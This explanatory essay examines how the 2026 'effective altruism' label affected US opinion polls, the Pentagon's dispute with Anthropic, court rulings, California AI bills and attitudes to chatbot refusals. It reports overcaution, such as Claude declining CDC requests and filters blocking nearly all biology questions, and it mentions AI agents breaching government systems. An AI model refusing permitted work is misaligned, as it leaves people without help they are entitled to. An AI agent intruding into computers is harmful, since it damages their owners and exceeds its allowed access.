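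Trump responded on 14 September, telling Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over", and he called the whole thing a hoax. Scribner reported that he compared it on social media to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. By the next day the Defense Department had posted its slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael had attacked the movement's ideology on Fox News. Forlini quotes Michael calling that ideology "dangerous" and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complaining of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm" the military.

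David Sacks, who had been accusing safety advocates of serving business interests for almost a year, suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 16 September 2026). Coxon's post and the Pentagon's were only about a week apart, so anyone trying to measure the effect of one has to account for the other.

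### The White House memo

The Pentagon's slogan was part of what Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described on 17 September as an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. The following week, a memo making a fuller case against them began circulating inside the White House. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The memo can't have started the campaign, because the Pentagon's post was already several days old. But the adviser wrote it with Trump in mind, so it indicates what Trump's allies thought would persuade him.

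According to Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo, its author wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accused the movement of putting foreigners before citizens, shrimp before families, people who don't exist yet before the living, and possible machine minds before Americans. The author also mentioned abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried. In a passage on "The Anthropic knot", the author named Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is the company's president, and her husband, who once led an AI safety philanthropy.

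Hardly any of this bears on whether AI is dangerous or whether anyone should test it before release. The connection to Amodei is also loose, since the author never directly tied him to abortion or veganism. The memo works by association, so a reader could skip the four-step chain and come to dislike Anthropic's safety proposals without forming any opinion about the risk.

The choice of target was also political. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had asked for a slowdown too, yet Trump's allies made Amodei the face of "doomerism". Sources told Curi and Caputo that he was an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. A senior official said the White House had advised against a meeting months earlier because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. The administration had already fallen out with Anthropic that year, so the label probably gave officials a new way to describe an existing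 opponent.

### Earlier exposure to the label

Many politically attentive Americans had heard the accusation before. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Sacks thought public distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict AI regulation or a halt to the most advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism.

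The label had also caused trouble within Trump's own movement. In May 2026 more than 60 of his supporters, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Effective altruists had been involved in the origins of Humans First, the group behind the letter, and Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that some Trump allies wondered whether the group was "astroturf", a campaign made to look grassroots to hide its rich backers. The signatories evidently didn't think the connection disqualified the proposal, though some may not have known about it.

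Other people may have come across the label through paid posts. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation published in November 2026, found that companies or political groups had likely paid more than 80 influencers on X to share articles favourable to the AI industry. The payments seem to have continued for more than a year. Some articles defended chip sales to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". Most posts did not disclose any sponsorship. One that did mentioned Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

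Zhang's results suggest that labels reduce trust most among people who haven't heard them before. If so, people who had spent a year reading about "doomers" had already lost some of that trust by September. A poll taken before the campaign would therefore already reflect the label's effect, and comparing it with a later poll would show only the effect of the additional attacks.

People who don't follow Trump's allies also heard criticism of effective altruism. Reason's *Is effective altruism really a doom cult?* (2026) put the question to a libertarian podcast audience on 18 September. Futrelle and Gyauch-Lewis attacked the movement from the left on 23 September and 12 October. Pollsters therefore had no clean comparison group, such as Democrats who had heard about Coxon but not about the supposed cult.

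### The autumn polls

The first polls came out almost too early to show the campaign's effect. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The Pentagon's slogan was only a few days old, so the CBS result is closer to a baseline than to a measure of how the campaign changed opinion.

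More people could have heard the attacks by 30 September, when Quinnipiac University Poll released its survey. On 8 October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The table gives the main results and a Politico figure from mid-September that Forlini cites.

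| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, cited by Forlini | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Importance of guardrails for AI | 74% very important, 17% somewhat |
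| Quinnipiac, 30 September | What AI companies should do about the pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | AI's effect on people's daily lives | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| AP-NORC, from Scripps News, 8 October | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast |

The figures in the table do not show a trend, because the polls asked different questions. Concern about extinction appears to rise from 63 to 73 percent during the campaign, and the share wanting a slower pace appears to fall from 77 to 64 percent a week later. On extinction, someone who considers it unlikely can still be "somewhat concerned" that AI could potentially threaten human survival, but might not call the risk moderate. On pace, Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, whereas AP-NORC asked how fast AI is developing.

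Forlini made a similar mistake in writing that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the campaign began. The evidence was Politico's 63 percent figure, but Politico published it as the campaign was starting, so it provides almost no evidence of how people reacted. The attacks may have backfired, but showing that would require polls with the same wording from before and after the campaign began.

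The Quinnipiac results are more useful for explaining why support for safeguards was so high. In that poll, 52 percent of adults worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own. Effective altruists are known mainly for warning about AI that acts on its own. A voter could decide that those warnings came from a cult and still want safety standards to protect against fraudsters, terrorists or hostile governments.

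This result also counts against Sacks's theory that the distrust is manufactured. If a few donors had taught the public to fear AI, the public's fears would probably look more like the donors' own. The donors could still have made people more anxious about AI in general, but they don't seem to have passed on their priorities.

Choosing Amodei as a villain may also have limited the campaign's effect. Only 3 percent of adults had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 percent had none. Most people therefore had little trust in Amodei to lose, unless they saw him as an exception.

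### The one repeated question

Only Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives can be compared directly with an earlier poll. The pollsters described the September answers as little changed from those they published on 30 March. Between the two polls, Coxon resigned, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and the administration declared the danger a hoax. Together, these events had almost no net effect on the share of Americans who expected more harm than good.

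There can be a small effect even when the measured change is near zero. If each poll interviewed 1,000 people chosen at random, chance alone could easily produce a gap of four percentage points between them. In the earlier illustration of the four-step chain, the label led about six people in a hundred to reject the safeguard. If a quarter of the public heard the label instead of half, the figure would be about three in a hundred, and two polls of this size would probably miss it.

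Two larger effects could also have cancelled each other out, since Coxon's post may have frightened some people while Trump reassured others. More alarming news also came after the campaign began. Singer mentions OpenAI agents' breach of the Australian government's Medicare database, which made international news on 23 September. On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies, which may have reassured some AP-NORC respondents if they heard about it before their interviews.

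The wording is also a problem, because the question isn't about safeguards. A nurse might expect AI to do her more good than harm and still want it tested, while a translator who has lost work to AI might expect harm and think safety tests are irrelevant. The question on independent standards is much more relevant, but a single result of 86 percent can't show whether support was 84 or 90 percent in August.

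Earlier polls at least indicate that support was already wide. Balara (2025) reported on a Fox News survey from December 2025 in which eight in ten registered voters wanted AI developed carefully and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. This was a demanding test of support because the alternative was the administration's main argument against regulation. The Quinnipiac question on standards mentioned slower development but not competition from rival countries.

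### Opinion of effective altruism itself

All these questions were about AI or the companies that make it, so they can't show whether people had heard of effective altruism or what they thought of it. Singer, who helped launch the movement, says The Economist found in October that a majority of people familiar with effective altruism's tenets supported it. He contrasts this with Trump's net approval rating of minus 26, also from The Economist.

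The comparison is less flattering than Singer suggests. Nearly everyone has an opinion of the president, whereas people who know the tenets of effective altruism are a select group, many of whom may have learned about it because the idea appealed to them. The result could also depend on how the interviewer describes the movement. "Using evidence to do the most good" would attract far more support than "valuing strangers as much as your own children", although both descriptions are defensible.

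Trump's low approval gave most Americans a reason to discount the label. Some of his opponents may even have thought better of effective altruism because he attacked it. His supporters had no such reason to discount the label, so any effect should be easiest to find among them.

### Republicans and the limits of national figures

A change of opinion within one party is hard to see in national totals. If three in ten adults call themselves Republicans, a ten-point fall in Republican support for safety standards would lower the national figure by only three points. If Democrats also became more supportive of standards because Trump had mocked the people proposing them, the national figure might not change at all.

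The 86 percent figure does roughly limit how large the campaign's effect could have been. Even if the 9 percent of adults who opposed the standards were all Republicans, only about 30 percent of Republicans would be opposed. The campaign may have turned a fair number of Republicans against independent safety standards, but it can't have turned most of them.

Democratic and Republican voters were not far apart on AI before the campaign started. In a Fox News (2026) survey of registered voters from 15 to 18 May, 83 percent of Democrats, 82 percent of independents and 77 percent of Republicans prioritized protecting the public interest. A month earlier, Fox News (2026) had found that 51 percent of voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent preferred the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. Thirteen percent of Republicans chose the Democrats. Voters did not yet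 seem to see AI as a partisan issue, although they have long seen climate change as one.

Republican concern about AI was already falling relative to Democratic concern before the campaign. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) presents a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025 in which 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In earlier surveys, going back to 2021, Republicans had been the more concerned party. If Republicans now turn out to be less worried than Democrats, the gap could therefore come from a trend that began before Trump or the Pentagon commented on effective altruism. To attribute the gap to the campaign, a researcher would need to see Republican concern fall after mid-September, and fall faster than it had before.

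The campaign is more likely to have damaged support for international agreements than for domestic safety standards. In Fox's May survey, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Trump has rejected an international slowdown, and a source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation". An attack on people who supposedly put foreigners first can appeal to Americans who want their country to act alone. It is harder to see why such an attack would make anyone object to an American inspector testing an American company's model.

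### No effect, a Republican effect, or too early

The simplest reading is that the campaign had little effect on support for safeguards among the public as a whole. Support was broad both before and after September, and most of the reasons people give for wanting safeguards have nothing to do with effective altruism. The polls can't rule out a shift of a few points that Coxon's warning and the hacks offset.

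It is plausible but unproven that the campaign changed opinion only among Republicans. They are the most likely to trust the source of the label, and party cues seem to have mattered a good deal to opinion on climate change. But Bannon and dozens of other Trump loyalists wanted the government to approve AI models before release, so a Republican who disliked effective altruists could still follow these loyalists and support the safeguard. The cheapest way to find out would be to repeat Fox's May questions with the same wording and report the results for each party.

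It may also be too early to tell. All the autumn polls appeared within about three weeks of the Pentagon's slogan, and many respondents had probably never seen it. The parties' wide gap on climate change took about a decade to open, while party leaders kept repeating their positions. Most voters will probably forget the slogan if Trump's officials lose interest in effective altruism. But if Republican candidates keep using it whenever an AI bill comes to a vote, even people who have never heard of Jacob Coxon may eventually learn their party's position on AI safeguards.

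## Has the label changed what governments require of AI companies?

The label has not stopped the American government from demanding safeguards, but it has probably influenced which ones remain. Officials can act on the label even when public opinion doesn't change. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has dismissed protections against discrimination as political and tried to blacklist Anthropic for keeping limits on the military's use of its model. But it has also arranged to examine powerful models before release and persuaded six companies to hire outside auditors.

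### The order against "woke AI"

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI. The Republican platform had promised this, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas". Biden's order did stress fairness. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* quotes the order's warning that irresponsible use of AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities", and says Trump described this focus as a "toxic" ideology. But the revocation also ended the requirement that developers of the most powerful models give the government their safety test results, even though that requirement had little to do with left or right.

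In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem must pay for the removal of its model.

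The executive order's stated reason is accuracy, and its first example, an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, is a good one. Trump used stronger language, saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The requirements are mild by comparison. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions it gives its model, and the order allows exceptions for national security systems. In detailed guidance that December, the White House budget office mostly asked for paperwork. Anthropic could probably comply more easily than a company that keeps its rules secret, because it publishes the constitution that its critics attack as effective altruist propaganda.

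The order treats some safeguards as political because its definition of DEI includes building concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" into a model. Suppose a developer finds that its model marks down job applicants with typically Black names, and retrains it to correct the error. An agency could object that the retraining encoded an ideology. The developer could reply that the definition also covers racial discrimination, but the outcome would depend largely on the official reviewing the case.

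One of the order's complaints is that a model refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. This complaint is about inconsistency, and it would be fair whatever the developers believed. The order doesn't mention effective altruism, extinction or refusals to help with weapons. Its label applies mainly to the safeguards that AI ethics researchers care about, and very little to those of the AI safety community.

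### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic did involve effective altruism by name. Anthropic's policy for military customers had always forbidden lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows that the Defense Department at first saw no security risk in these limits. The department gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military did with its model, Claude.

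In autumn 2025 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. The department answered that no supplier should have a veto over lawful operations. People can argue for either position without mentioning anyone's ideology.

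On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. The relevant part of his memo was titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", so the label was in the policy itself several weeks before the final break.

He was milder in person at a meeting on 24 February, where he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and Claude's capabilities "exquisite". But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats implied both that Anthropic endangered national security and that national security depended on it.

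Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and of placing "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives". He also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The press quoted the phrase "sanctimonious rhetoric" again during the September campaign.

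The analysis came afterwards, in a four-page memo by Emil Michael dated 2 March. It was the only analysis behind the formal designation. Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record connected this complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

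The claim about disabling Claude failed in the California court, where the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could access a model once the military had installed it. Government lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That incident involved a different kind of safeguard. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which refuses more requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. There was no indication in the record that the agency suspected malice.

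### What two courts decided about motive

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the penalties. According to Breaking Defense (2026), she wrote that the stated reasons seemed "pretextual" and that the real motive seemed to be retaliation. She made a final ruling in August. A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government under the other law.

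| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main cause of the exclusion | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Evidence on timing | The Pentagon had lived with the same limits for two years, and acted the day after Amodei's public refusal | Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon kept offering it work until it refused |
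| Result | Set aside the designation and barred the wider penalties | Left the exclusion from Pentagon systems in place |

Both courts asked what had changed by February 2026. Anthropic's beliefs and its two limits had not. The Pentagon's demand, Anthropic's refusal and the publicity were new. Because the refusal and the publicity came together, the timing doesn't show which one prompted the government's action. The courts also differed on the burden of proof. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to show that it would have acted the same way without that speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit left Anthropic to prove the cause.

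Lin treated the insulting posts as direct evidence of retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit's majority thought such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official act is lawful. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces passages in which the majority points out that Hegseth's post, "for all its flourishes", was about the clause Anthropic refused.

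Neither court found that the Pentagon had acted because it believed effective altruists were dangerous. The record gives some reason to doubt that it did, since officials who thought fanatics ran a company and were likely to sabotage the army would be unlikely to keep negotiating with it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

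The label may still have made the penalty harsher. A dispute over a contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the federal housing finance agency had to stop too, or why a company that makes boots for the army couldn't use Claude to do its accounts. An official who wants to ban a supplier from the whole government needs a claim about what sort of company it is, and the "effective altruism" label provided one. This is a guess, because anger at the company's public refusal would also explain why the penalties were so broad.

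The label certainly hurt the government's case in California. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, an article for the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, saw the decision as a lesson in the trouble officials cause when they attack a business on social media. The Pentagon's defenders can make their case without the insults. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That is a serious argument, and it does not depend on the supplier's philosophy.

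Good motives don't help a company either under the D.C. Circuit's reading. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law is about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association, explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean only skilfully arranging or controlling something, so training a model to behave in a certain way counts. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive, subversive acts and not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. If the majority is right, no proof of sincerity, however costly, would protect a use restriction that the Pentagon considers a risk.

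The case is not over, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In April the court had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California ruling doesn't help Anthropic with this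 exclusion because it concerned the other law.

Whatever the courts decide, the Pentagon has changed what it requires of AI companies, but probably not because of the label. It used to accept suppliers' limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its standard terms now forbid such limits. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of Hegseth's post, though Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed to was "safety theater". Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The Pentagon's new terms are the clearest case of a government removing a safeguard while attacking its author's ideology. But Hegseth wanted the "any lawful use" clause from every supplier, including those with no connection to effective altruism, so he would probably have demanded it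 without the label.

### California's two bills

California provides a rough comparison because state senator Scott Wiener proposed two AI safety bills in successive years, and opponents questioned the motives behind both.

The first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with effective altruist funding, which made the bill easy to attack. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that such regulation rested on an illusion of existential risk pushed by a few "delusional" think tanks. Other opponents did not question the supporters' motives. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would hurt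 academic research and open models, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a small model in a risky setting could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. In the terms used earlier, this was a performance challenge, not a value challenge. Newsom may also have worried about an industry that pays a lot of tax in California, but he could have had that worry whatever he thought of the sponsors' beliefs.

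After vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, what the state should do instead. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53, the second bill from State Senator Scott Wiener, followed much of this advice. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require audits or a way to shut models down.

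Supporters of California's SB 53 also faced suspicion. In August 2025 OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, subpoenaed Encode, a small nonprofit that sponsored the bill. OpenAI sought information about any links to Musk and Encode's communications about the bill. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. About two weeks after the signing, David Sacks accused Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, of pursuing regulatory capture.

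Accusations about motive therefore can't explain much of the difference between the two outcomes. SB 53 required far less of companies, and it was backed by a review whose best-known member had opposed SB 1047. Both differences fit the environmental cases, in which cheap remedies and outside review seemed to matter more than labels. The attacks on SB 1047 could have persuaded Wiener to ask for less the second time, but the veto alone gave him enough reason to do so.

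### Testing and audits under the same administration

On 29 September 2026, exactly two years after Newsom's veto, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that revived plans for outside audits. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Nobody knows yet how strict the auditors will be.

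The accord came two weeks after the Pentagon's "Americanism, not effective altruism" post and four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling. AI safety advocates had been asking for outside audits for years. If the label influenced officials as the four-step chain predicts, this administration should have been the least likely to seek them.

In June, an executive order set up a voluntary arrangement under which the government can examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. That restriction was much broader than the limits on Claude's use for which the government had punished Anthropic in February. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's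 request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures amount to licensing, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Despite these measures, the label may have had some influence. Forlini describes the attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit anxiety about AI before it "hardens into legislation", and the accord and the testing arrangement are both formally voluntary. But the administration had other reasons to avoid a law, such as fear of falling behind China and of a fall in the stock market. Mocking the advocates may also have made it easier to adopt some of their ideas, because a president who has just called fear of AI a hoax can accept auditors without appearing to give in to the people who asked for them.

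### What changes when the reason is national security

A safeguard can survive when officials replace its original advocates' reasons with national security. Testing is the best example. Biden's order required developers to share safety test results. Trump revoked it, but seventeen months later his administration wanted to examine models before release. Officials who don't believe that AI might exterminate humanity can still want to know whether a new model can hack into a power station.

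But the new reason protects fewer people. No version of the argument about China covers someone whom a biased program turns down for a flat, because that isn't a national security problem. Britain made the same change in February 2025, when its government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers did this without calling anyone a cult, which suggests that a focus on security tends to push concern about discrimination aside by itself, though the government may also have wanted to please the US government.

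The British institute still does much of the work that the AI safety community cares about. It tests advanced models, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The risks that safety researchers fear most are easy to describe as threats to the state, so safety researchers lose less from the new justification than ethics researchers do.

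Handling AI testing as a security matter also makes it more secretive. In early November, The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its testing arrangement. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of what a model can do to a power grid could help attackers. But it also keeps outsiders from knowing whether officials delayed a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its developer. Anthropic has had reason to wonder about this since February. SB 53 is weaker in most respects, but it requires companies to publish their frameworks, so anyone can read and criticize them.

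Safeguards that restrain the government itself have the poorest prospects. A test before release gives officials information and power over companies, whereas a ban on mass surveillance reduces officials' own power, and they can cite national security to refuse it. Amodei made a practical argument to the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control, which a general could accept without sharing any of Anthropic's values. Hegseth called the concern understandable but still rejected the restriction.

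## Do people reject a chatbot's refusals because they distrust its makers' motives?

There is little evidence that people reject a chatbot's refusals because they distrust its makers' motives, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. People dislike refusals even when they don't know which company made the chatbot, and even when it declines only because it lacks the answer. Losing the help and feeling judged could account for most of this dislike. Distrust of the company may still matter for some requests, most likely political ones.

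### How chatbots come to refuse

Refusals are based on written rules, such as Anthropic's usage policy and Claude's constitution. During training, developers reward a model for answers that fit such rules, which teaches it to decline some requests. Because the model learns a tendency rather than a list of forbidden words, it can wrongly refuse or answer a request unlike those in its training.

Companies then add filters, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes filters that stop the model from responding when a request or an answer looks dangerous. The user is notified, and a less capable model answers instead. OpenAI also combines trained refusals with filters and looks for signs of misuse afterwards.

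Filters block harmless requests partly because those requests can look just like harmful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A question about that research could easily look like one about making a poison.

The other reason is that Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin". Because dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate filter stops many more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in a million biology questions come from someone planning harm. A filter that blocks 99 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest would stop about 10 dangerous requests and 10,000 harmless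 ones per million.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made this margin much wider and blocked almost all biology questions. The newsletter Understanding AI ran the headline *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, one outside tester found that the system handed about 8 percent of a broad set of tasks to a weaker model, and another recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules and retrained it, which cut these handovers by about 85 percent. Professional drug research still goes to the weaker model.

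A user blocked by such a filter may suspect its makers of zealotry when the cause is a badly set threshold. But whoever set the threshold had to decide how many harmless questions to block for each dangerous one, and that decision depended on how bad they thought a catastrophe would be. So a critic who thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger can reasonably object to the threshold too.

### How often models refuse by mistake

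Outside the filtered subjects, mistaken refusals have become rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which came out in September, reports tests with harmless questions on sensitive subjects in seven languages. The table shows the percentage of these questions that each model refused, first through the developer interface and then on Claude's consumer website, where Anthropic adds its own instructions.

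| Model | Developer interface, no added instructions | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Anthropic chose the questions for these tests and ran them without its separate filters. The figures therefore reflect what the models learned in training, and a biologist or security engineer could get far more refusals than the table shows.

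With the added instructions on the website, Fable 5.1 handled 99.5 percent of harmful requests safely, up from 94.7 percent without them, but it also began to refuse about three harmless questions in a thousand. Safer models don't have to refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did and also refuses fewer harmless ones. If models keep improving in this way, people will have fewer refusals to resent, whatever they think of the companies.

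### Five reasons to resent a refusal

People who complain about the same refusal may have quite different objections:

- They wanted help and didn't get it.
- They feel accused, because the chatbot implied that only a bad person would ask.
- They understand the rule but think it is wrong, as an adult novelist might about a ban on explicit scenes.
- They think the chatbot favours one political side, for instance because it will joke about one party's leader and not the other's.
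- They suspect the company of having a hidden reason for the rule, such as an ideology it wants to spread or a lawsuit it wants to avoid.

Only perceived political slant and suspicion of the company's motive involve ideology, and either can occur without the other. Someone who notices a slant may blame the text the model learned from, without thinking that anybody intended it. It is also possible to find a chatbot's answers perfectly balanced and still believe that fanatics run the company.

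The reasons people reject a refusal also call for different remedies. With a better filter, people get the help they had been refused, and a politer message may keep them from feeling accused. Neither would satisfy someone who objects to the company itself. A developer has to rule out simpler explanations, such as unmet requests or an accusing tone, before it concludes that its reputation is causing complaints.

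### The cost of losing the help

People dislike even refusals that involve no moral judgement. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 responses to general questions, none of them about politics or religion. Some responses were correct, some contained invented facts, and in most groups some were refusals such as "I'm unable to answer that question." When a refusal came with a reason, the reason was a lack of information or conflicting information, never safety.

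Participants liked correct answers best, false answers second and refusals least, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Nobody could have attributed these refusals to an ideology about AI risk. Participants who had seen the chatbot refuse also did not take its caution as a sign that its other answers were more accurate.

Refusals on ethical grounds do worse than those on technical grounds. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 single-request contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. To find the refusals, he labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a language model to sort the rest. Ethical refusals cited law, safety or propriety, while technical ones cited a limitation, such as having no access to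 today's gold price.

Normal answers won 36 percent of their contests, technical refusals 16 percent and ethical refusals 8 percent. Ethical refusals won 4 percent of their contests against normal answers. Pasch adjusted for the models involved, response length and what the rival model did, and found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21.

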